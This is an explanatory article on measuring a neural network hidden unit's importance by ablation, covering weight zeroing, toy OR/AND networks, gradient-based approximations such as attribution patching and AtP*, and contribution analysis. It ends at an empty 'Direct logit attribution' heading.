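# Measuring a Hidden Unit's Importance by Removing It

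## What is removed when a hidden unit is ablated?

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of many small, similar steps called units. Each unit takes in several numbers and passes on one. A network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, takes in pixel values and produces ten scores, one for each digit. The units in between are called hidden units because their values appear in neither the input nor the output. Training sets the constants of the calculation through a long series of small automatic corrections. Nobody decides what a particular hidden unit should be for, so anyone who wants to know has to find out after training.

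The word "ablation" comes from biology, where experimenters damage or remove tissue and see which abilities suffer. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, is usually credited with bringing it to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. To ablate a single hidden unit, researchers remove it, run the network again on the same inputs and compare the results. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky proposed scoring a unit by the difference between the network's error without it and its error with it, and they trimmed the units that scored lowest. Other researchers have wanted such scores to help them understand networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined recurrent networks neuron by neuron and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.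 Such inspection shows when a neuron is active, but the natural way to test whether anything later in the calculation depends on the neuron is to remove it.

But "taking a unit out" can mean several different edits to the calculation, and they do not all take out the same thing.

### Units, weights and outputs

In the simplest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the units sit in layers and each layer feeds the next. Write h_i for the activation of unit i, the number it passes on for a given input. Unit k in the next layer first forms a weighted sum,

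z_k = b_k + Σ_i w_ki·h_i,

and then applies a fixed function f, so that h_k = f(z_k). The number w_ki is a weight. It is an outgoing weight of unit i and an incoming weight of unit k. The constant b_k is the bias of unit k. A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older networks often used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Either way f bends, and most of the difficulty with ablation comes from the bend: if f were a straight line through zero, the effects of removing several units of one layer would simply add up.

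Image networks use convolutional layers, in which each set of weights slides across the whole image and produces a grid of activations called a channel or feature map. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) treat each feature map as one unit and ablate all of it at once.

A classifier's last layer gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. If there are two possible answers, and the correct one has a logit of 2 and the other a logit of 0, the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. The logit margin is the correct answer's logit minus another answer's, which is 2 in this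 example. Experimenters often prefer the margin to a count of right answers because the count changes only when the margin changes sign. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the difference between two names' logits as its main measure for a task in which a language model has to pick one of the names.

### Zeroing the outgoing weights

Suppose an experimenter sets every outgoing weight of unit i to zero. In the sum for each unit k of the next layer the term w_ki·h_i becomes 0·h_i, and all the other terms stay as they were, because the other units of unit i's own layer do not depend on it. Now suppose instead that the experimenter leaves the weights alone and clamps the activation, that is, overwrites h_i with zero whatever the input. The same term becomes w_ki·0. The new sum is in both cases

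z_k − w_ki·h_i.

Unit i affects the output only through the z_k, so if every z_k is the same under both procedures, everything computed after that is the same too. Zeroing all the outgoing weights, including those on any connections that skip a layer, is therefore the same operation as clamping the activation to zero. Mozer and Smolensky use a third notation, in which a coefficient α multiplies each unit's outgoing activation, so that α = 1 gives an ordinary unit and α = 0 gives a unit with no influence on the rest of the network.

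The quantity w_ki·h_i is the contribution product, and removing the hidden unit changes the next layer's sums by exactly −w_ki·h_i, whatever f is. The change in a receiving unit's activation can differ from the contribution product because it also depends on that unit's sum before the removal. For example, an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 give a contribution product of 1.5. If the receiving ReLU unit had a sum of 2, removal lowers the sum to 0.5 and the unit's activation falls by the full 1.5. If the sum was 1, it drops to −0.5 and the activation falls by only 1, from 1 to 0. If the sum was already −1, the activation is zero both before and after the removal.

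Morcos and colleagues stress that they performed their ablations "in activation space, rather than weight space". Clamping a whole unit's activation to zero has the same effect as zeroing its outgoing weights. Clamping it to another constant c is equivalent to zeroing those weights and adding w_ki·c, where w_ki is the original weight, to the bias of each unit k. Zero remains a common clamp value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses it to silence the top 1% of a language model's units for each grammatical phenomenon, then repeats the test with a mean value. However, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that task-specialised units rarely rest at zero.

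### Zeroing the incoming weights

Many published experiments instead set the incoming weights and the bias of unit i to zero, so its sum is always zero and its activation is always f(0). For ReLU, f(0) is 0, and the result is the same as a zero clamp. For a sigmoid, f(0) is 0.5, so the unit no longer responds to its inputs but still sends 0.5·w_ki to every unit k of the next layer. This has the same effect as removing unit i and adding 0.5·w_ki to the bias of each unit k.

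Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, zero only the incoming weights of units in a small digit-recognising network. They explain that this is enough because they trained the network without biases. A ReLU unit with no bias and no incoming weights outputs zero, whereas a unit with a bias would output the constant f(b_i), which could be large. For the convolutional network in the same study they zero the biases too, as do Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Some convolutional networks also apply batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel, between the weighted sum and the ReLU. This step can turn a sum of zero into a positive constant, so its scale and shift must also be zeroed for the channel to output zero.

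Some experimenters zero both the incoming and outgoing weights, as *Generation mechanism of cell assembly to store information about hand recognition* (2019) does for a group of strongly active hidden units. When the network is run without training, zeroing the incoming weights has no further effect, because a unit with no outgoing weights cannot influence the rest of the network.

### Transformers, and removals of less than a unit

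A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each position carries a long vector called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Attention heads and MLP blocks add to this vector in layer after layer. The heads bring in information from earlier positions, while the blocks work on each position separately. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a single MLP neuron's contribution as its activation times one row of a weight matrix. That row holds the neuron's outgoing weights, so the contribution product is now a vector, and ablating the neuron subtracts that vector from the stream. A normalisation layer then rescales the stream before the next component receives it. The scale depends on the whole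 vector, so removing one neuron's contribution also slightly changes the size of every other contribution that the next component receives.

An ablation can also test a single connection instead of a whole unit. Zeroing one outgoing weight w_ki changes the input sum of unit k by −w_ki·h_i and leaves the other units in k's layer unchanged. Unit i may matter a great deal through its other weights even if this one doesn't matter at all. Mozer and Smolensky say that their α coefficients would work just as well on connections, and mention that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure.

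In a language model, an experimenter can also remove a neuron's activation at just one position in the text. The model applies the same weights at every position, so zeroing a neuron's outgoing weights silences it everywhere, whereas overwriting its activation can be limited to a single token. Because the MLP handles each position independently, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes, this edit at first changes the residual stream only at that token, though later attention heads may carry the change to subsequent tokens. *A Implies B* (2024) applies the same approach to attention heads, replacing one head's activation at one position and scoring the result by a logit difference. A neuron with no effect at the last token can still be essential three tokens earlier, so a score for one position should not be treated as a score for the whole neuron.

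### Two small networks

Two networks small enough to check by hand show how much the effect of a removal depends on what comes after the unit. Both start with an input x and two hidden units that compute the same thing, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x). At x = 1 both activations are 1. The networks differ in how they combine a and b:

- the saturating network: y = ReLU(a+b) − ReLU(a+b−1)
- the threshold network: y = ReLU(a+b−1)

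| Units removed (x = 1) | a + b | Saturating network, y | Threshold network, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either unit alone is enough to produce the output in the saturating network, but the threshold network requires both. For activations of 0 or 1, the saturating network computes a logical OR and the threshold network computes a logical AND.

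The rule for the next layer holds in both networks, since deleting a lowers each sum that contains it by exactly 1. In the saturating network, the first term falls from 2 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0. Because y subtracts the second term from the first, these changes cancel. The threshold network has only the second term, so y falls from 1 to 0. Deleting a therefore leaves the saturating network's output unchanged but removes the threshold network's entire output, even though a has the same activation, incoming weight and outgoing weight into ReLU(a+b−1) in both.

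The effects of removing each unit alone also don't add up to the effect of removing both. Removing both lowers the output by 1 in either network, but the separate losses sum to 0 in the saturating network and 2 in the threshold network. This mismatch is called interaction. The table is for x = 1 and does not hold in general. At x = 0.5, the intact saturating network still gives y = 1, but without a it gives 0.5, so even in that network each unit can make up for the loss of the other only on some inputs. Incomplete removal would also change the results. A sigmoid unit with zeroed incoming weights still outputs 0.5, and with that value in a's place, the threshold network gives 0.5 at x = 1 instead of 0.

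Both cases appear in the literature. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate one weakness of perturbation methods with a network much like the saturating one. Two of its inputs are 1, and setting either one alone to 0 leaves the output unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) presents the two cases as an OR gate and an AND gate inside a larger network. Replacing one correct input with an incorrect one changes the AND gate's output but not the OR gate's.

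### Three things "importance" can mean

After removing the unit, the experimenter still has to decide what to compare. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual test as measuring how far performance drops, and adds that one might more generally look for a large change in the output. The output can change without affecting performance. If a unit raises all the logits by the same amount, removing it changes every logit, but softmax gives the same probabilities as before, so the loss stays the same. The same change in output can also make the error larger or smaller, depending on the right answer. In the threshold network, removing unit a changes y from 1 to 0. If the right answer was 1, the squared error rises from 0 to 1; if it was 0, the error falls from 1 to 0, which means the unit was doing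 harm.

Overall accuracy can hide a unit's effect on individual classes. Meyes and colleagues removed single units from their digit network, which had 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing another lowered it by only 1.4. Removing a third lowered it by 25.4 points but made the network better at recognising fives. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found severe damage to particular classes with little change overall. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two declines account for about half of the overall drop. A claim that the unit is important therefore has to specify what it is important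 for.

The remaining meaning is need, which is whether the network would still require the unit after having the chance to adapt. The threshold network shows how much this can differ from the other two meanings. Removing b eliminates the whole output at x = 1, where y drops from 1 to 0. But the network has no lasting need for b, because if training can adjust the remaining weights, it only has to double a's outgoing weight, and ReLU(2a−1) equals the original function for every x.

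Trained networks often behave like this. Meyes and colleagues removed filters from VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, and then retrained it. The network recovered most of its lost accuracy within a single episode of retraining, even with up to 80% of one layer's filters removed. Mozer and Smolensky trained networks with eight hidden units to output one of four input bits, selected by two control bits. They then removed one hidden unit at a time, retraining after each removal, until four remained. All 100 runs succeeded, whereas 17% of the networks that started with four hidden units never learned the task.

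The choice of which weights to cut matters again if the network is retrained after the ablation. The training update to an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activation, so a unit that has lost only its outgoing weights will start to regrow them unless the experimenter holds them at zero. A ReLU unit whose bias, incoming weights and outgoing weights are all zero gets no updates and stays removed.

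If a network recovers its performance when it is retrained after a unit is removed, that is good evidence that the network can be made smaller, but weak evidence about how the original network worked. Retraining changes the weights, so the remaining units may be compensating in ways they weren't before the removal.

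## How is a deletion score computed, and how is it approximated?

The direct method is to run a set of examples with and without the unit and average the change in loss. Mozer and Smolensky's version of this score, which they called the unit's relevance, ρ_i, is the rise in the error E on the training set. Changes in opposite directions can cancel in the average. If removing a unit adds 1 to the loss on half the examples and subtracts 1 on the other half, its relevance is zero, so the individual differences are worth keeping too.

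Computing deletion scores exactly is slow because every unit needs its own pass through the data. Scoring n units on p examples takes on the order of n·p runs of the network. Mozer and Smolensky's networks had a handful of units, but a network with 10,000 hidden units and 50,000 test images would need 500 million runs. Language models can require even more, because experimenters often want a separate score for each neuron at each position in the text. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such neuron-position pairs for Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Storing the intact run and recomputing only the layers after the unit shortens each run but doesn't reduce the number of runs. The usual solution is to use the intact run to predict the result of removing each unit.

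### A derivative in place of a deletion

Mozer and Smolensky's coefficient α turns deletion into a slide from α = 1 down to α = 0, so the relevance is E(α=0) − E(α=1). The slope of the error at the starting point is

∂E/∂α = lim (γ→1) [E(α=γ) − E(α=1)] / (γ − 1).

They assumed that the quotient on the right stays roughly the same down to γ = 0, where its denominator is −1. That gives ρ_i ≈ −∂E/∂α_i. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the slopes for training, computes this slope for all units at once, with every coefficient kept at 1. Because α_i multiplies h_i, the slope equals h_i·∂E/∂h_i, so the estimate is the negative of the activation times the gradient.

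The slope fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky used a running average that keeps 80% of the old value at each step. They trained their networks on squared error but measured relevance with absolute error, because the slope of the squared error becomes very small as the output nears the target. Suppose the target is 1, the trained network outputs 0.99, and the output is proportional to α. Deleting the unit takes the output to 0 and the squared error from 0.0001 to 1. But the squared error has a slope of −0.02 at 0.99, so the estimate is about 0.02, fifty times too small. The absolute error has a slope of −1 everywhere below the target, so its estimate is 0.99, exactly the amount by which the absolute error rises.

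The choice of error measure can reverse a ranking. Mozer and Smolensky trained networks with four binary inputs to switch on when inputs A and B are both on or, as an exception, when all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule and the other learned the exception. The rule unit accounts for fifteen of the sixteen input patterns, and over 100 trained networks its average estimated relevance was 1.49, against 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error the figures were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranks the exception unit higher. The networks learn the exception last, so most of the remaining error, and therefore most of the slope of the squared error, comes from that one pattern.

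In another task, they compared the estimate with real deletions of input units. Only input A was needed to get the answer right. Deleting it raised the error by 5.36 on average, whereas the estimate was 0.46. For the other three inputs, both figures were close to zero. The estimate therefore identified the right input but was more than ten times too small. That was adequate for trimming, which uses only the order of the scores, but it would be a poor measure of how much a unit matters.

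### First-order and second-order estimates

The same estimate drops out of a more general formula. Write L(h) for the loss as a function of one unit's activation, with the rest of the network left to run as usual, and let c be the replacement value. Taylor's formula gives

L(c) − L(h) = (c − h)·L′(h) + ½(c − h)²·L″(h) + …

When c = 0, the first term is −h·L′(h), which is Mozer and Smolensky's estimate. The second term accounts for a slope that changes at a constant rate between h and c.

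Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, use both terms to train networks on a stream of changing tasks. Their method protects useful weights and perturbs the others, so it needs a fresh score at every training step. They define the "true utility" of a weight w as the loss with w set to zero minus the loss with w intact. Calculating it exactly would take one extra forward pass per weight. They approximate it by −w·∂L/∂w (first order) or by −w·∂L/∂w + ½w²·∂²L/∂w² (second order). For a hidden unit they define the utility in the same way, with the activation set to zero. (The contribution utility, a score made from activations and outgoing weights, avoids even the gradient.)

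A unit's utility can also be computed from its outgoing weights, since setting them all to zero removes the unit. Elsayed and Mahmood add up the separate utilities of those weights. At first order this introduces no additional error, because the sum of w·∂L/∂w over the outgoing weights equals h·∂L/∂h. But the second-order formula also contains a mixed derivative for each pair of weights, and they drop these terms to reduce computation.

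The saturating network, y = ReLU(a+b) − ReLU(a+b−1), shows the error this shortcut can cause. Take x = 1, so that a = b = 1 and y = 1, and let the loss be (1 − y)². Unit a has two outgoing weights, one into each ReLU. Zeroing only the first changes y to 0, and zeroing only the second changes y to 2. Either way, the loss rises from 0 to 1. The second-order estimate for each weight is also 1, so the estimates sum to 2. But removing a zeroes both weights, which leaves y at 1 and the loss at 0, so the unit's true utility is 0. The shortcut overestimates it by 2 because it leaves out the mixed term, which is −2.

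To check their estimates, Elsayed and Mahmood trained a network with five inputs and 50 hidden units to add two of the inputs. At every step they ranked the weights by true utility and by each approximation, then measured how well each approximate ranking agreed with the true one. The second-order ranking agreed best throughout. The first-order ranking got worse once learning levelled off, which they attributed to gradients zigzagging near the solution. Mozer and Smolensky's problem with squared error probably contributes too, because the slope vanishes near a perfect fit and only the curvature still distinguishes one weight from another.

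This test covers only weight rankings in one very small network, so it is weak evidence about the size of a unit's effect in a large one. Elsayed and Mahmood also acknowledge that their utility assumes all other weights stay fixed, and say a better measure would include interactions between changes in different weights.

### Where the slope misleads

The first-order and second-order estimates can both be wrong even for a network with a single ReLU. Let y = ReLU(a+b−1.5) with a = b = 1, so that y = 0.5. The slope of y with respect to a is 1, so the first-order estimate is that deleting a will lower y by 1. In fact y falls by only 0.5, because ReLU cannot go below zero. Adding the second-order term leaves the estimate at 1, because ReLU is a straight line on either side of its bend and so its local second derivative is zero. The bend is at a = 0.5, halfway along the path from a = 1 to a = 0,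 and derivatives taken at a = 1 give no information about it.

The approximation can also underestimate a unit's importance. In the saturating network at x = 0.6, both units have an activation of 0.6 and the output is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. A small change in a's activation shifts both terms equally, so the slope is zero, and so is the estimate. Yet deleting unit a lowers the output to 0.6. Such false negatives are usually more harmful than overestimates, because an experimenter who checks the highest-scoring units with real deletions will discover an overestimate but has no reason to check a unit that scored zero.

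Measuring the slope at several points can reduce this error. The exact effect is the integral of the slope along the path, and integrated gradients, an attribution method, approximates that integral by averaging slopes. In the first example, dividing the path into five equal steps and taking the slope at the start of each gives 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The estimated drop is then 0.6, much closer to the true value of 0.5. For a single unit, though, this isn't worth doing, because each extra point requires another run of the network, and deleting the unit would take only one.

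### Attribution patching

In language models, experimenters often replace an activation with the value it takes on a contrasting prompt, a procedure called activation patching. One of Kramár and colleagues' prompt pairs asks for the country of Barcelona in one prompt and of Beijing in the other. Attribution patching, or AtP, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, is the first-order estimate for this kind of replacement:

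(h_other − h)·∂L/∂h.

For an attention head's output, which is a vector, the product becomes a dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component on a pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues propose using AtP as a filter, ranking the components by estimated effect and then actually patching the top ones. When they average over many prompt pairs, they first take the absolute value of each estimate so that positive and negative estimates can't cancel.

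They found two common causes of false negatives. The first is saturation, the problem from the example at x = 0.6. It is especially common in attention, where a head compares a query vector with a key vector for each position and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. Suppose one of two positions scores 8 higher than the other. The higher-scoring position has a weight of 0.9997, and the softmax curve is almost flat there. A patch that makes the scores equal reduces that weight by about 0.5, but the linear estimate predicts a reduction of about 0.003.

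The correction recomputes the attention weights exactly with the replaced query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Neurons also have a nonlinear activation function, so Kramár and colleagues take each neuron's value after that function. Patching before or after it has the same effect on the model, but patching after it leaves one less nonlinearity to approximate with the gradient.

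The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an effect of −0.90 through one later layer, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate exaggerates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 for that effect and 0.01 for the total, which is a tenth of the true value.

To disrupt such cancellations, a procedure called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by L − 1. If the neuron in the example is in a ten-layer model, blocking the later layer gives 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The result is 1.08/9 = 0.12, close to the true 0.10.

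Kramár and colleagues looked for evidence that cancellation caused the errors. Among the neurons with the largest corrected errors, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation was the cause. The median ratio was 0.77 among components with a direct effect. But a third neuron with a large corrected error had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

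AtP with both corrections is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. AtP beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in random order and patching them in blocks, and AtP\* generally improved on it. They recommend AtP\* for single prompt pairs but plain AtP for neuron effects averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt, which makes GradDrop less useful for the extra compute it requires.

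These tests measure how well the estimates rank components, not how close the estimated sizes are to the true ones. The estimates are also judged against activation patching, so even a perfect estimate would rate a backup head as unimportant if that head has little effect until another is removed. AtP\* also did noticeably worse in the reverse experiment, which inserts activations from the original prompt into a run on the contrasting prompt. Kramár and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation for this.

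### A bound on what the estimate missed

Even with both corrections, AtP\* may overlook an important component. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a statistical check on every component outside the top K estimates. They patch many random subsets of components, including each component with a small probability p (1% or 3% in their experiments). They estimate a component's own effect as the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. Each run supplies data about all the components.

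Next they choose a threshold θ and use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, to see whether the data rule out an effect of θ or more. They test every component outside the top K and keep the least convincing result. The bound is the smallest θ that still passes, and it supports a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than θ". Kramár and colleagues describe this as bounding the probability of remaining false negatives, but in practice the experimenter fixes that probability and the method gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed component.

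In one of the single-prompt examples, the bound settled on the largest missed component reasonably early. With many prompt pairs, the check took much less computation than verifying 1,024 components on each pair.

The guarantee assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and that the effects of patching several components roughly add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for one of them is off by p times the sum of its interactions. With p = 0.03 and x = 1, deleting random subsets of a and b would give an average drop for a of 0.97 in the threshold network (true value 1) and 0.03 in the saturating network (true value 0). These errors are small, but a component's error grows with the number of components it interacts with, which could be very large in a model with billions of neuron-position pairs.

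### How large the errors are

Some of the remaining error might have come from the layer normalisation of the residual stream, which Nanda had singled out as a particularly awkward nonlinearity. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by comparing GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation and a control fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Attribution patching was no more accurate without normalisation, which suggests that other nonlinearities cause most of the error. However, the test patched the residual stream, and the result may differ for single units.

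In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for the source of the error in the curvature of the whole network. If patching changes an activation vector by δ, the second-order term that attribution patching leaves out is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. They divided the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A reliability score far below 1 means the estimate is probably sound, while one near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

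Zhang and Wang found that calculating the correction from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, which takes almost no computation, produced errors of more than 750%, worse than making no correction. This local curvature was between 2 and 66 times smaller than the curvature of the full network and almost uncorrelated with it.

Calculating the full second-order term worked much better. Dividing the path into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. If the second derivatives change smoothly along the path, the error with K steps is at most a constant times ‖δ‖³/K². ReLU doesn't meet this condition at its bend, but the smoother activation functions in many language models do. The constant isn't known in advance, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each path. The resulting one-step bound held for 82% of the cases they checked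 in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

Once the gradient is available, computing the second-order term for one component takes another backward pass, which is usually more work than measuring the component's effect exactly with a single forward pass. The second-order correction therefore saves computation only when one extra backward pass can be used for many components.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still calls the adequacy of the first-order approximation an open problem. It reports that gradients taken halfway between the original and replacement activations give estimates close to the measured effect at the point where the model reads out its answer. When the data are mirrored, gradients at the starting point give an error about twice as large as the midpoint error and opposite in sign.

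The accuracy of attribution patching can also differ sharply between models of the same general kind, so a check on one model may not hold for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between the two methods' effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

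A few exact measurements are therefore needed to expose bad estimates, and they can also help correct them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors follow patterns. In a demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Errors on the same prompt tended to have the same sign, and each component's errors tended to be similar across prompts of the same task.

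One method for a single prompt measures a small sample of components exactly, then uses the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. It adds the median error of the sample's estimates to the estimates for the components left unmeasured. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to measure the components with the largest estimates.

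The gains were larger for effects averaged over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured attention heads on some prompts of a factual-completion task, then used the gradient estimate's average error for each head to correct its estimates on new prompts. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the old measurements alone, with no gradient estimate, was 6 to 15 times worse. The gradient estimate evidently captures much of the variation between prompts, and its error stays fairly constant.

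## Can importance be read off a unit without removing it?

The importance of a unit in the last hidden layer can be read off without removing it if the network's output is a linear function of that layer, y = b + Σ_i w_i·h_i, with no activation function after the sum. Deleting unit i then changes y by −w_i·h_i, and the effects of several deletions add up. A single run of the network on a given input therefore gives the exact effect of deleting any unit in that layer for that input.

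An experimenter who also knows the target can work out the change in loss without another run.

This fails one layer earlier. In the saturating network, y = ReLU(a+b) − ReLU(a+b−1), unit a has an activation of 1 at x = 1 and two outgoing weights of 1, one into each ReLU. The sizes of its contribution products add up to |1|·(1+1) = 2, but its deletion effect is 0. In the threshold network, y = ReLU(a+b−1), the same unit has a single outgoing weight of 1, so its score is 1 and its deletion effect is also 1. The score ranks the two cases in the wrong order because it leaves out everything that happens after the next layer's sums.

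A cleverer formula built from the same two quantities would not help either. Multiplying the weights into the saturating network's first ReLU by 10 and dividing that ReLU's outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, with or without a, because ReLU(10a+10b)/10 equals ReLU(a+b). Yet a's score rises from 2 to 11. Rescaling can also make a score too low. The expression 100·ReLU(0.01a + 0.01b − 0.01) computes the same function as the threshold network, but a now scores 0.01, although deleting it still removes the whole output. A contribution product measures the change on the receiving unit's scale, which is arbitrary if that unit is hidden. Only a score of exactly zero is conclusive, because a unit that adds nothing to any later sum cannot affect the output.

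### Contribution analysis

Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* builds on contribution analysis, which Sanger introduced in 1989. Sanger calculated the contribution product by multiplying a hidden unit's activation, its weight into an output unit, and the sign of that output's target. A positive product means that the unit pushes the output towards the right answer. He argued that the product would be more informative than either the weight or the activation alone, because a large value of one contributes little if the other is small.

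Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. He arranged the contributions in a three-dimensional array with one entry for each combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern. A slice for one output unit shows how each hidden unit contributes to it, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it affects. He then analyzed each slice using principal components analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of numbers varies most.

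Shultz and Elman extended this to networks that add hidden units during training and connect each one directly to the outputs and to later hidden units. Some of these networks had to add two numbers and compare the sum with a third. The contributions fell into three clusters, for "greater than", "less than" and "equal to", and the hidden unit mainly separated equal from unequal. An experimenter can use this analysis to learn what a unit is for, which a deletion score alone doesn't show.

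The contributions are less suited to predicting how much removing a unit would matter. When a network has several hidden units, removing one also changes the later hidden units that depend on it, and its direct contribution to the output doesn't include those changes. Another reason is that the output units are sigmoids, so the effect of removing a contribution depends on the sum it is part of. Removing a contribution of 1 lowers a sigmoid's output by 0.23 if the sum was 1, but by only 0.01 if the sum was 5.

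Shultz and Elman found that multiplying by the target's sign seemed to obscure part of the solution in a task where the network had to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point lay on. They noted that a network computes its output without access to the targets, though without the sign one cannot tell helpful contributions from harmful ones. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the sign and used the plain product of weight and activation.

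In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria uses contribution analysis to predict the effects of damage. His network learned to read 2,998 one-syllable words aloud. He gave it 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as it needed, because he wanted to model acquired dyslexia, which required a network that deteriorated gradually. Removing any single hidden unit had very little effect. Because the network has only one hidden layer, subtracting the contributions of any group of removed units gives the damaged network's output sums exactly, which doesn't work in deeper networks.

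### Contribution utility

More recent work uses the contribution product to decide which units a network can do without while it is still learning. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks gradually lost the ability to learn. On a series of two-way image classification tasks, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a small fraction of little-used units with new ones. It needs an up-to-date score for every unit at every training step, which rules out scoring units by actually removing them.

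The contribution utility of unit i is a running average of the sizes of its contribution products:

c_i ← η·c_i + (1 − η)·|h_i|·Σ_k |w_ki|

With η = 0.99, each step keeps 99% of the old value. Dohare and colleagues reason that if a unit contributes little to a receiving unit, other units' contributions can overwhelm its own. That is a sensible argument about low scores, but it doesn't imply that a unit with a high score is needed. Taking absolute values makes the score more misleading for units like a in the saturating network, because it hides that a's two contributions cancel further on.

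Dohare and colleagues' version of the utility first subtracts the unit's average activation. Suppose a unit's activation alternates between 4.9 and 5.1 and it has one outgoing weight of 1. The uncorrected utility is about 5, but nearly all of that is a constant that the receiving unit's bias could supply. The mean-corrected utility is the average of |h_i − f̂_i|·Σ_k |w_ki|, where f̂_i is a running average of the activation h_i. In this example, it is 0.1. When the algorithm discards a unit, it adds the average contribution f̂_i·w_ki to the bias of each receiving unit, so the network loses only the variation that the corrected utility measures.

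A new unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding it leaves the network's output unchanged. Its utility is also zero, so the algorithm would immediately remove it. To prevent this, Dohare and colleagues protect each new unit for a set number of updates, such as 100. The zero correctly estimates the effect of deleting the unit now, but it doesn't indicate what the unit will do once training has given it nonzero outgoing weights.

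The final utility divides the mean-corrected contribution by the total size of the unit's incoming weights, on the reasoning that a unit with small incoming weights can change its function faster. The resulting score no longer estimates the effect of deleting the unit. Two units with identical contributions can differ tenfold in utility if one has incoming weights ten times as large.

With continual backpropagation, a network trained on a sequence of 5,000 image tasks was more accurate at the end than on the first task. In a separate test on handwritten digits, where the algorithm replaced one of the 2,000 units in each layer every five or so examples, almost no units went permanently silent. But these results are fairly weak evidence that the utility measures importance, because the algorithm needs the ranking to be right only at the bottom. Silent units are the easiest case, since they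 score exactly zero. If the score overrates a duplicate, the only harm is that the duplicate stays.

### Direct logit attribution

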